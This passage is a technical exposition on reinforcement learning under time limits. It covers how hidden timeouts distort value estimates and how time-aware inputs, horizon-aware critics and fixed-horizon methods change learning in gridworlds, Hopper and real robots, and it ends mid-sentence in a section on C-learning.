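A constant risk of ending has the same effect on expected returns as discounting. Suppose that after each reward the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The agent is sure of the next reward, but it receives the one after that only if the episode continues once, which has probability γ. It receives a reward i steps later still with probability $\gamma^i$. The expected undiscounted sum is therefore

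$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

which is the discounted return from a task that never ends. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this equivalence and trace it to work by Derman in 1970. They caution that it holds only in expectation. If a task pays 1 per step, for example, the discounted return is always 1/(1 − γ), while the return with random stopping has the same mean but differs from one episode to the next.

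If the agent already discounts by γ, the apparent risk of 1/T multiplies the discount factor by 1 − 1/T. In the one-state task, an undiscounted learner therefore computes the value of an endless task with a discount factor of 0.999, and a learner with γ = 0.99 computes it with a factor of 0.98901. Because the change from 0.99 to 0.98901 is small, the hidden time limit distorts the second learner's estimate much less than the first's.

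A fixed deadline affects future rewards differently from a constant risk of termination. Suppose an agent would collect a reward 500 steps from now. If the episode has a 1 in 1000 chance of ending at each step, the probability of receiving the reward is about 0.61 at every point in the episode. With a fixed deadline, the agent is certain to receive it if 600 steps are left and cannot receive it if 400 are left. Under the constant risk, a reward 2000 steps away would still have a probability of 0.14, although an episode limited to 1000 steps would end before then.

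If episodes ended at random with a constant probability at each step, a clock would be useless, because the number of steps taken would not help predict how many were left. The agent would have no reason to start favouring immediate reward at any particular step. Hopper would lose as much expected future reward from a final dive at step 999 as at step 10. A time-unaware agent with a fixed time limit learns values suited to these random endings, even though the time limit always falls at the same step.

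The risk in the one-state task is constant because the agent is always in the same state. With several states, the apparent risk can vary between them, so the learner may in effect apply a different discount factor in each. Ribera Borrell and colleagues stress that in many applications the stopping time depends on the policy. Here the stopping time is fixed, but the apparent risk in each state still depends on what the agent does.

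A made-up task with two rooms shows how this can mislead an agent. Room X gives a reward of 1 per step and room Y gives 1.3. The agent starts in X and can move to Y at any time, but it cannot go back. The episode lasts 1000 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The agent should move at once, for a total reward of about 1300.

Suppose, however, that the agent starts out by staying in X and only very rarely tries the door, at a random step. The apparent risk of timing out in X is then about 1 in 1000 per step, and one-step bootstrapping gives X a value of about 1000. When the agent does enter Y, it has about 500 steps left on average, and the episode always times out there. The apparent risk in Y is therefore 1 in 500 per step, and its estimated value is 1.3 × 500 = 650. Y gives more reward per step, but entering it appears to lose 350. The agent therefore keeps staying in X, its rare visits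 to Y still start at random times, and the estimates do not improve.

A Monte Carlo learner with the same experience would avoid this mistake. On average, it has as much time left when it tries the door as when it stays, so it can fairly compare the returns of about 650 after moving with those of about 500 after staying. Stronger discounting also removes the mistake. With γ = 0.99, one-step bootstrapping gives Y a value of about 109 and X about 91.

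### The Two-Goal Gridworld

The distortion can also make a state appear valuable when the agent has too little time left to benefit from it. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid with a goal worth 50 in the top-right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom-left. Each move costs 1, and staying in place is free. Every episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. They trained tabular Q-learning agents with random actions and γ = 0.99, lowering the learning rate over time so the estimates settled.

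A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49, because one move costs 1 and earns 50. This is true however many steps are left, since the agent needs only one. For a cell farther away, Pardo and colleagues assume that one third of the moves coincide with the timeout. The target is then just the cost of the move, −1. On the other two thirds, the agent bootstraps from the next cell. If v(d) is the time-unaware value at distance d from the larger goal, then

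$$v(d) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + 0.99\,v(d-1)\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66\,v(d-1).$$

The weight of 2/3 is correct if the agent is equally likely to visit a cell with three, two or one steps left. Random starts and random actions make this nearly true. The weight is slightly off near a goal, because some episodes end early there and the agent visits the surrounding cells a little less often with one step left. A different policy could change the weight considerably.

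The table compares these estimates with the best possible values for each number of steps left, all calculated from the rules of the task.

| Distance from larger goal | Time-unaware Q-learning | True, 3 steps left | True, 2 steps left | True, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At distance 4 the goal is always out of reach, so the agent should stay where it is and earn 0. The estimate is 12.0 because bootstrapping links moves that cannot all happen in the same episode. An agent that starts at distance 4 arrives at distance 3 with two steps left, which is too few to reach the goal. But it bootstraps from the single estimate for distance 3, which includes visits with all three steps left, when the goal is within reach. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of values to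 states that are out of reach.

The leak is another case of the agent learning a deadline as a constant risk of timeout. From distance 4, the agent must make three moves without a timeout and then a fourth to reach the goal. The learned values correspond to a probability of (2/3)³, or about 0.30, that it gets to make the fourth move. The true probability is zero, because the agent never has more than three steps. On a large enough grid, the estimates would stay positive up to distance 7.

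The estimate for staying in place is inflated too. At distance 4 it is 0.66 × 12.0, or about 7.9, because the agent bootstraps from the same cell on two thirds of those steps. This is still below 12.0, so the agent sets off and incurs the penalty for three moves that achieve nothing. Pardo and colleagues found that the time-unaware agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there. The learned values are also wrong for a task without a time limit, where the value at distance 4 would be 44.6.

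The time-aware agent had a separate table of action values for each time step. It learned the best policy, which is to head for the closest goal if there is enough time to reach it and otherwise stay in place.

Here, however, the agent does not need a clock to act well. Every episode starts with three steps left, so the best policy is to head for a goal from cells within three moves of one and stay put everywhere else. The time-unaware Q-learning agent could have followed this policy, which depends only on position, but its Q-values led to a different one.

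Monte Carlo methods avoid this leakage, as Pardo and colleagues note, because they use complete returns. No episode that starts at distance 4 includes the reward of 50. Suppose that an agent always heads for the larger goal and that visits with three, two and one steps left are again equally common. The average returns from distances 1 to 4 are then 49.0, 31.3, 14.3 and −2.0. Because the average from distance 4 is negative, the agent would learn that it is better to stay in place there.

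These averages still combine situations that require different actions. At distance 3, the figure of 14.3 is the mean of about 46.0 with three steps left, −2.0 with two and −1 with one. An agent there with one step left would move when it should stay. This does no harm in the gridworld, because an agent that follows the best policy is at distance 3 only at the start of an episode.

Accurate averages are not enough to choose the best action in a state when that action depends on the time left, as in the Last Moment problem.

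## Giving the agent the remaining time

The most direct remedy for a hidden time limit is to include the remaining time in the agent's input. In the time-aware version of PPO that Pardo and colleagues tested, the code scales the remaining time to between −1 and 1 and appends it to the observation, so Hopper's observation grows from eleven numbers to twelve. The robot, the rewards and the learning algorithm stay the same.

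### The number and its scale

If the remaining-time input is scaled to run from 1 at the start of an episode to −1 at the timeout, its value with k of T steps left is 2k/T − 1. In a 1000-step episode, it falls by 0.002 at each step. Scaling keeps this input in roughly the same range as the others. A raw count would start at 1000, while Hopper's velocities never exceed 10.

The elapsed time works as well as the remaining time if the time limit never varies, because each elapsed time then corresponds to exactly one remaining time. Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent could even measure the elapsed time itself by counting from the start of the episode. They chose the remaining time because it still works when limits vary. Suppose some episodes last 100 steps and others 1000. After 90 steps, the agent has either 10 steps left or 910, and it can't tell which from the elapsed time. The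 code should divide the remaining time by the same constant in every episode, because if it divides by each episode's own limit, an input of one tenth can mean 10 steps or 100.

Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems where the time limit can change from one run to the next. He proposed two value-based algorithms that adapt to a new limit without further training.

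Current software can give the agent either the time elapsed or the time remaining. Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* documents TimeAwareObservation, which adds the number of steps taken to the observation, as a whole number or scaled from 0 to 1. (One line of the documentation describes the unscaled value as the steps remaining, but the examples count upwards.) The wrapper is optional, so the standard Hopper task still doesn't show the agent the time. In SB3 Contrib, an add-on to the widely used library Stable-Baselines3, *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* defines a wrapper that adds the fraction of the episode remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. Pardo and colleagues now recommend Tonic, a library whose agents support time-awareness.

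A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, combines PPO and the SB3 Contrib wrapper with a discount factor of 0.9999. At that setting, a reward 1000 steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, so in a 1000-step task the values the agent learns would depend on the time left even at the first step.

### Learning values with a clock

The critic now estimates a value for each combination of state and steps left. With k = T − t, this value is the expected return up to the time limit:

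$$v_\pi(s,k) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,]$$

After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the one-step target for $\hat v(s,k)$ is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for whatever reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',k-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the agent is given the remaining time, learning values is backward induction with samples in place of known probabilities. The estimates for one step left depend only on observed rewards, so they can converge first. They then provide accurate targets for two steps left, and so on back to the start of the episode. With a neural network the order is less strict, because an update for one remaining time also shifts the estimates for similar remaining times.

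The rule treats a timeout exactly like a fall. Bootstrapping at the timeout would require the estimate $\hat v(s',0)$, which is never trained because no step begins with zero steps left. The correct value is zero, as in backward induction.

### Nineteen control tasks

Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 continuous control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Episodes lasted 1000 steps, except in Reacher, which has a limit of 50. They trained each version with the same ten random seeds, at γ = 0.99 and at γ = 1, and plotted the average sum of rewards against training steps. Both versions treated a timeout as the end of the episode, so they differed only in the time input.

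At γ = 0.99, the time-unaware agent often matched the time-aware one early on, then reached a plateau. Pardo and colleagues give Walker2d and Humanoid, two simulated walking robots, as examples. They attribute the plateau to aliasing, which distorts the agent's value estimates more as the agent improves and more of its episodes reach the time limit. At γ = 1 the gap was wider, and the time-unaware agent's results often diverged drastically.

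The gap grows with γ because the remaining time then affects values over more of the episode. For a Hopper that balances on the spot in a 1000-step episode, the remaining time barely affects the value the critic learns during the first 700 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, that value has fallen to 30% of its initial level by step 700.

The plots show undiscounted sums of rewards, so an agent trained at γ = 1 directly optimizes the reported score. Lowering γ to 0.99 makes it less harmful for the agent not to see the remaining time, but the agent then optimizes a slightly different objective. Some of the difficulty at γ = 1 might also come from PPO's other settings, which Pardo and colleagues took from the original PPO paper. But the agents with and without the remaining time used the same settings, so the settings can't explain the gap on their own.

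Pardo and colleagues claim that giving the agent the remaining time helped on "multiple tasks", but not on all 19. They suggest several reasons why agents without this information often do fairly well. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as with the five-minute limit in a standard set of Atari games. The agent may rarely encounter the same state at different remaining times. The observation may also indicate the time indirectly, for example through the distance covered. A robot that always runs at the same speed could work out the time from its position, although Hopper's default observation leaves the position out.

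The remaining-time input could help by giving the critic more accurate targets during training, or by letting the actor choose different actions as the timeout approaches. The comparison cannot separate these effects because both the actor and the critic received the input. Separating them would require another version in which only the critic receives it. An independent replication of the full comparison is also hard to find, so the evidence across all 19 tasks comes largely from one set of experiments with one algorithm.

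### Hopper's final jump

Knowing the remaining time changed the agent's behavior in Hopper. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with a limit of 300 steps, or 2.4 seconds, and compared their average poses at the end of the episode. The time-aware agent reliably learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would fall if the simulation continued.

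This is worthwhile because of how the reward is calculated. At each 0.008-second step, the agent receives its forward speed in metres per second, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright. The speed rewards over an episode therefore add up to 125 times the distance in metres. An extra 10 centimetres adds 12.5, about as much as the bonus for staying upright for 12 or 13 more steps.

Diving is the robot's best choice only if the dive ends just as time runs out. Suppose, with invented speeds and no torque penalty, that steady hopping at 2 metres per second earns a reward of 3 per step. A dive averages 3 metres per second and earns 4 per step for 20 steps, after which the robot falls and the episode ends. With exactly 20 steps left, diving earns 80 and hopping earns 60. With 100 steps left and no discounting, diving at once still earns 80, but hopping for 80 steps and then diving earns 320. With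 no time limit and γ = 0.99, diving is worth about 73 and hopping forever is worth 300.

The jump is therefore reasonable for an agent that has to maximize reward over 300 steps. The robot's posture has no value after the last reward, so staying ready for another hop would reduce the distance travelled without any benefit. The jump is a fault only if the designer wanted a robot that keeps moving. In that case the objective was wrong, because it gave no weight to anything after step 300.

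Neither of the time-unaware agents learned the jump. A stationary policy cannot delay the jump until the end of the episode, because the posture from which the robot should jump looks the same throughout. A robot that jumped from that posture would usually do so far too early.

At γ = 1, the time-unaware agent learned to balance on the spot, which Pardo and colleagues describe as actively staying in place. It earned little more than the bonus for staying upright, about 300 per episode. This is a poor policy even for an agent without a clock, since steady hopping doesn't require one and would earn about 900 at the speed in the example. The likely cause is the training. Without discounting, the time-unaware critic's errors are large, so the benefit of a slightly better hop is hard to detect, whereas an early fall loses up to 300 in bonuses. Balancing avoids that loss, and the agent may never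 have received a clear enough signal to improve on it. Pardo and colleagues report that the large discount factor destabilized training, but they did not test this explanation.

### Last-moment behaviour in other robots

Similar behaviour has appeared in work on physical robots. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) used PPO in simulation to train a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy's input included a target position and the time left to reach it. Episodes lasted six seconds, and the reward for being near the target came only at the end, so the robot could choose its own route and pace.

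When the reward period was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, much like the Hopper's dive. Rudin and colleagues note that this would cause a crash on the real robot, where no reset follows. They gave the reward over the whole final second, long enough that the robot had to stop at the target and stand there stably. This removed the incentive to dive, even though the policy still observed the remaining time.

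Rudin and colleagues also encountered a different last-moment behaviour, in which the policy waited for most of the episode and then suddenly ran towards the target. Discounting caused this. Walking incurred penalties for torque, acceleration and hard footfalls, and starting later reduced their weight without delaying the reward for arriving, which came at a fixed time. With γ = 0.99, delaying a penalty by 100 steps cuts its weight to 37%. To counter this, they added a small penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target.

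Rudin and colleagues had previously bootstrapped at timeouts to imitate an endless task. Here they gave both the actor and the critic the remaining time, so they stopped bootstrapping at timeouts, as the target rule above requires, and found that training became more stable.

Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, call the same pattern of waiting an "idle-then-rush" strategy. They wanted a robot arm to finish tasks such as stacking cubes or opening a drawer at a scheduled time. They gave the policy the remaining time and penalized early or late completion, but with these measures alone the robot could still wait, then rush and finish on time. They therefore also limited how fast the handled objects could move, with a stricter limit when the schedule allowed more time.

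On the tightest schedule, the resulting policy was 18% to 48% faster than an ordinary one in three real-world tasks. For example, it placed a cube in a box in 3.25 seconds on average instead of 6.24. This speed came from an earlier policy, not from the time inputs. Jia and Chen first trained a policy without time inputs to finish as fast as possible. They then trained the time-aware policy to copy it, because simply adding the time inputs to the fast policy and continuing to train could destroy what it had learned.

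### Tasks with times in the specification

In some tasks the reward depends on the time, so the agent needs a clock even to predict the next reward. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) considers tasks written in a formal language for timed requirements. In one task, a small wheeled robot must stay in one region from second 15 to second 20 and reach another between seconds 33 and 35, while avoiding obstacles.

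They turn each specification into a tube, a safe region whose position and size change over time. The reward is positive inside the tube and negative outside it, so the same position can earn a positive reward at second 10 and a negative one at second 18. The agent uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as high returns. Both the actor and the critic receive the elapsed time t alongside the state, so the action-value function becomes Q(x, u, t), where x is the state and u the action. Because the agent receives the elapsed time, it doesn't need the record of past states that some earlier methods had to store.

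Elapsed time is a natural choice here because the requirements refer to fixed times and the length of the task never changes. If the length varied, the agent might need both the elapsed and the remaining time. The published algorithm does not mark the last transition of an episode, although its value function counts reward only up to the time limit. An implementation therefore has to stop bootstrapping at that limit.

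Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on the wheeled robot, a cart balancing a pole and a simulated spacecraft. The trained policies met the specifications, although the cart briefly strayed outside its tube. The experiments do not compare the same agent with and without the time input, so they do not measure how much that input helps. A policy without it would presumably struggle, because the correct position depends on the time.

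Other robots need to know when an outside event will happen. *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026) adds the time to impact to the observations of a four-legged robot that has to intercept a target, because a position alone does not specify when the robot should arrive.

### When the clock is wrong

A policy that observes the remaining time can come to rely on it too much. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing random happens, the best policy can be a fixed sequence of actions that depends only on the time. Pardo and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage, because such a sequence may be easier to learn. But it would fail if something pushed the agent off course.

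The SB3 Contrib wrapper therefore has a test mode that holds the remaining-time input constant, so that developers can check whether an agent has merely memorized a sequence. The wrapper's description gives the constant as zero, but the code sets it to 1. The difference could matter a lot for an agent like the time-aware Hopper, which might dive at once if the input were zero, indicating the end of the episode, but would have reason to keep hopping steadily if it were 1, indicating that a full episode remained.

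Rudin and colleagues effectively ran the second kind of test, though for another purpose. To measure energy use at different speeds, they kept the target three metres ahead of the robot and fixed the remaining time at a constant value. The policy walked continuously, although it had never trained in that situation. In simulation it covered 100 metres, which must have taken much longer than the six seconds of a training episode. The robot walked slowly and safely when the fixed remaining time was long, and faster when it was short. The policy responded to the remaining time it was given, with no apparent effect from how long it had actually been walking.

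Jia and Chen designed their policy to allow this kind of control. It receives a second number, the time ratio, which sets how fast its clock runs. At a ratio of 0.5, a clock that starts at four seconds takes eight real seconds to run out. In simulation, lower ratios led to longer completion times and generally gentler movements, with success rates close to 100%. A person can change the ratio while the robot is working. But the policy trained with different ratios, so these results do not show how an ordinary time-aware agent would respond to a clock running at the wrong speed.

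Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested that situation in a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations rather than rewards. The simulated robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 time-stamped images from the episode. When Zhang and An multiplied the time stamps by 1.5 and left the images unchanged, successes fell from 47 to 18 out of 50, and in every failure the robot pressed the button too early. When they halved the time stamps, the robot made extra repetitions instead.

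The demonstrations had encouraged this reliance on the clock because their pace was so steady that elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time. The policy had learned to use elapsed time as part of deciding when to press the button that marked the end of the task. In Hopper, the time left determines which action is best, but in the cube task elapsed time was only correlated with the number of completed repetitions, so a policy that used it could fail as soon as the pace changed.

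Removing the time input after training also shows how much an agent relies on it. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding the Time to Think* with a small network that decides how long a game-playing program should plan before its next move, while the game carries on. The network was trained with PPO, and its inputs included the number of steps taken so far. The table gives the average score in three games with the normal time input and with that input set to zero.

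| Game | Normal time input | Time input set to zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2245.6 | 1571.2 | −30% |
| Tetris | 44.0 | 37.6 | −15% |
| Snake | 15.18 | 15.94 | +5% |

The network evidently relied on the time in Pac-Man, where it also tended to plan less later in the episode. In Snake, the clock seems to have made little difference. These figures measure how much the network relied on the clock rather than how much it benefited, because a network trained without the clock might have managed well. A zero is also not a neutral input, since depending on the encoding it could stand for the start of the episode or for a time that never occurs.

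For Hopper, Pardo and colleagues state that the time-aware robot would fall if the simulation were extended, but the original paper reports no measurements from longer runs or from runs with a frozen or shifted clock. Freezing the clock at its starting value would show whether the agent can hop indefinitely as long as its input never indicates that the end is near. Letting the clock run past the time limit would test the agent on inputs below −1, which are outside the range on which the network trained and for which the training objective does not specify how the robot should act.

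## Value functions built around a horizon

An agent with a clock input still has to learn from data how value depends on the time left. Some methods instead build that dependence into the value function. These "horizon-aware" methods differ in which parts of the agent receive the horizon and in what kind of horizon they use. If only the critic receives it, training may improve, but the trained policy cannot act on the time left. The horizon can be either a deadline, which gets one step closer at each step, or a receding horizon, a look-ahead of constant length that never runs out.

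### A critic that counts the steps left

The term "horizon-aware value function" comes from *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018), which studied noise in policy-gradient methods like PPO. These methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the critic's estimate, from the return before each update. Several groups had reported that updates were much less noisy when the baseline depended on the action as well as the state. Tucker and colleagues found that learned baselines of this kind removed hardly any more noise than ordinary ones. Errors in the learned value function mattered far more, and one obvious defect was that most critics ignored the time limit.

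Their critic has two outputs, a predicted reward rate $\hat r(s)$ and an offset $\hat V'(s)$. With k steps left, it combines them as

$$\hat V(s,k) = \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\hat r(s) + \hat V'(s).$$

The fraction is the discounted number of steps left, $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}$, or k when γ = 1. In the one-state task with a reward of 1 per step, a rate of 1 and an offset of 0 give the true value at every step. The critic only has to learn these two constants, whereas a network with a plain time input has to learn the whole curve.

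The formula also suits a robot with a steady gait. For a stationary policy, the value with k steps left is the unlimited value minus the part that lies beyond the deadline:

$$v(s,k) = v(s) - \gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\,v(S_{t+k}) \mid S_t = s\,].$$

After enough steps, the robot's present posture has little effect on its later one, so the expectation is close to an average value $\bar v$ from any starting state. Setting $\hat r = (1-\gamma)\bar v$ and $\hat V'(s) = v(s) - \bar v$ then reproduces $v(s,k)$. The rate $\hat r$ captures the long-run gait, and the offset $\hat V'(s)$ captures whether the robot's current position is better or worse than average.

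The formula works badly when value changes abruptly with the time left. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, a cell three moves from the larger goal is worth 46.0 with three steps left and 0 with two or one. If those three cases are equally common and γ = 0.99, the least-squares fit gives 38.3, 15.4 and −7.7 for three, two and one steps left. The critic would therefore assign the cell a value of 15.4 with two steps left, when the agent can no longer reach the goal.

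Tucker and colleagues tested the critic with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid. Episodes lasted up to 1000 steps, γ was 0.99, and each method ran with five random seeds. TRPO with the horizon-aware critic outperformed plain TRPO on all three robots. It also outperformed TRPO with an extra baseline, whether that baseline depended on the state alone or on both the state and the action.

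Tucker and colleagues also compared their formula with simply giving the critic the remaining time as an input. They write that the formula "performs favorably", but they report the results only as plots. With three tasks and five seeds, the evidence is stronger for giving the critic the time in some form than for using this particular formula.

### Why the policy stays stationary

The policy in these TRPO experiments received only the state, whereas in the time-aware PPO of Pardo and colleagues both the policy and the critic received the time. The experiments therefore show that giving the critic the time can help even when the policy doesn't receive it, but they leave open how much more giving it to the policy would help.

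The critic makes the training signal less noisy by avoiding the large errors that a flat value estimate causes near the start and end of an undiscounted episode. Subtracting a more accurate baseline does not change the average update, because the baseline is the same for every action the agent might have taken.

But a critic can't give the policy information that the policy's input lacks. Without the remaining time as an input, the actor couldn't time the jump in the Last Moment problem or Hopper's final dive, even with a perfect horizon-aware critic.

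### A finite-horizon correction to PPO's advantages

Training can also use the time left without giving it to the policy or critic network as an input. PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which subtracts the critic's value for the starting state from the λ-return. The λ-return is a weighted average of return estimates, in which the estimate that counts j real rewards has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{j-1}$.

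The λ-return is a weighted average of n-step return estimates, and a timeout that counts as the end of the task limits how long those estimates can be. With k steps left, the longest uses k real rewards and no bootstrapping. It gets its own weight plus the weight of all the longer estimates that are no longer possible, a total of $\lambda^{k-1}$. With λ = 0.95, this is under 1% with 100 steps left, 63% with ten and 100% with one.

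A finite-horizon correction spreads this leftover weight over all the available estimates in proportion, so that the weights become

$$w_j = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{j-1}}{1-\lambda^k}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, k.$$

With ten steps left, the longest estimate then gets about 8% of the weight instead of 63%. If the critic is accurate for each remaining time, all the estimates are correct on average, so the correction affects only the noise. The longest estimate includes the largest number of random rewards, so giving it less weight may make the advantages less noisy.

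If the critic's input does not include the time, the correction can also reduce the resulting errors in the advantage estimates. In the undiscounted one-state task, every action has a true advantage of zero. With ten steps left and a critic that always predicts the Monte Carlo average of 500.5, the usual weights give an advantage of about −307 and the corrected ones about −34. On the last step there is only one estimate to weight, so both give −499.5.

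The correction is safest at timeouts, where the number of steps left is known in advance. If code also applies it when the Hopper robot falls, the weights depend on when the fall happened, and therefore on the same chance events that the estimates are meant to average over. The result can be biased even with a perfect critic.

### One value for every horizon

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate value function $V^h$ for each horizon h from 1 to some maximum H. It estimates the discounted sum of the next h rewards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates every one of them:

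$$V^h(s) \leftarrow V^h(s) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s') - V^h(s)\,\big], \qquad V^0 = 0.$$

Here α is the learning rate. The value for each horizon bootstraps from the value for the horizon one step shorter, down to zero steps, where the value is known exactly. One transition improves the estimates for all H horizons at once, which is the efficiency gain Harada had argued for.

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, had described the procedure in 1988 but left it untested because the computation grows with the horizon H. A Hopper agent would need 1000 value functions to cover a full episode. Predicting the returns of a fixed policy takes less computation if each update uses n real rewards and skips the horizons in between. With H = 64 and n = 8, this takes 15 operations per step instead of 64. The shortcut doesn't work directly for choosing actions, because the best action can differ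 at each skipped horizon.

De Asis and colleagues mainly wanted to make learning stable. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, approximate values and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated, a combination known as the deadly triad.

In a small example of this mechanism, one weight w represents the values of two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the agent learns only from moves out of the first state into the second, with γ = 0.99. The target for the first state is then 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w starts positive, the target exceeds the current estimate, w, so the update raises w, which raises the target further. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% at each update, without limit.

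In the fixed-horizon version, each horizon has its own weight, and no value function is used in its own target. The target for the one-step weight is always 0, so that weight shrinks by 10% at each update. As it approaches 0, so does the target for the two-step weight, and the same then happens at each longer horizon in turn.

De Asis and colleagues ran the fixed-horizon method 1000 times with H = 100 on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem on which ordinary temporal-difference learning diverges. The weights rose at first because all horizons started with identical weights, which made the method behave like the ordinary one. They then consistently converged to a solution that gave the correct values.

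The argument assumes that the horizons do not share weights, but training 64 separate neural networks would take a lot of computation. De Asis and colleagues therefore trained a single network with shared hidden layers and an output for each horizon and action. They compared it with DQN, a standard version of deep Q-learning, on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Over 30 runs of 500,000 frames, the fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily and varied less between runs. DQN diverged immediately with γ = 1.

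This comparison left out target networks, the delayed copies of a network that DQN normally uses to keep its targets stable. Adding them improved DQN slightly, but it still performed well below the fixed-horizon agent. Stability may not explain the whole difference, as De Asis and colleagues suggest that predicting many horizons also helped the shared layers learn more useful features.

### Acting on a receding horizon

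Once an agent has values for every horizon, it must choose which to use when it acts. In a time-limited task, it could use $Q^k$, where k is the number of steps left, which would give the time-aware policy from backward induction. De Asis and colleagues' example algorithm instead always acts on $Q^H$, the values for the longest horizon, apart from occasional random actions. It evaluates actions over the next H steps regardless of how much time is left, so its policy depends only on the state.

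In the Last Moment problem, the same values lead to different behaviour depending on whether the agent keeps the horizon fixed or counts it down. With H = 10, jumping from A is worth −8 and staying is worth 1, because the agent could still jump on the tenth step. An agent that looks ten steps ahead at every step therefore never jumps, because staying always has the higher value. If it instead counts the horizon down as the episode progresses, it uses $Q^1$ on the last step and jumps.

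A receding horizon that is too short makes the agent permanently short-sighted. In the earlier Hopper example, a dive earned more than steady hopping over 20 steps but ended in a fall. With H = 20, the agent therefore dives at the start of the episode. With H = 21 or more, its best plan is to hop first and dive later. Because the horizon moves forward with every step, the agent keeps postponing the dive and hops indefinitely.

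For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, any H at or above the turnpike integer K is long enough. De Asis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1000 randomly generated 8 × 8 grids, where most disagreements with the best action for a 64-step horizon occurred at the shortest horizons.

A horizon long enough for optimal play isn't always the best for learning. De Asis and colleagues built a slippery maze in which a random action replaces the chosen one 75% of the time and each step gives a reward of -1. The goal is 14 moves from the start, but the best policy takes 61.77 steps on average. They tested horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps without discounting, over 100 episodes.

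The agent did badly with H = 8. It cannot reach the goal in eight moves from the starting position, so every action there has a true value of exactly −8 and the values don't show which action is best. With H = 16 the goal is just within reach, and the agent did considerably better than with 32 or 48. De Asis and colleagues had expected randomness in the distant future to make long predictions worse. Their result comes from early learning in one maze, where the lower noise of a shorter horizon apparently outweighed its less accurate objective.

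Acting on a receding horizon does not by itself prevent state aliasing during training. For that, the code must also bootstrap at timeouts.

### Using horizons to explain a policy

Fixed-horizon values also show when an agent can expect its rewards. The expected reward on the h-th step from now is the difference between two neighbouring values, with the discount removed:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+h} \mid s,a] = \frac{q^h(s,a) - q^{h-1}(s,a)}{\gamma^{h-1}}.$$

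*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo et al., 2025) uses fixed-horizon value functions to explain individual actions. It replaces the reward with an indicator that is 1 when a chosen event occurs and 0 otherwise. The method then gives the probability that the event will occur at each future step.

One test of the method used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. Every attempted move uses a unit of fuel, including the one in ten that traffic blocks. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicted a pickup around steps 4 to 5 and a delivery around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it predicted a visit to the petrol station first and a delivery only around steps 23 to 29. An ordinary value function would give a single number for each case, whereas the predicted times show that one unit of fuel determines whether the taxi drives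 straight to the passenger or refuels first.

Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact ones. They found mean squared errors of at most about 0.0006 and conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest individual errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and reached 0.78 for actions it did not choose. A user who asks why the taxi didn't take some other action could therefore get a badly wrong answer in an unusual state.

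They also proved that the underlying learning method converges when a table stores the values and the policy being explained is fixed. Convergence also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. De Asis and colleagues' proof for linear approximation needed a further condition, on the errors at neighbouring horizons, that is hard to check in practice.

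In this method, only the value functions used for explanation have a horizon. The taxi's policy depends on its position, its fuel and whether it has the passenger, and adding the explanation does not change that policy. The horizon moves forward with each step, so every prediction covers the same number of steps ahead.

### C-learning: a policy that counts down

In C-learning, the policy itself receives the horizon. Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, studied agents that have to reach a given goal g. They defined $C^*(s,a,g,h)$ as the probability of reaching g from state s within h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The function is 1 if s already meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't and h = 0. Otherwise,

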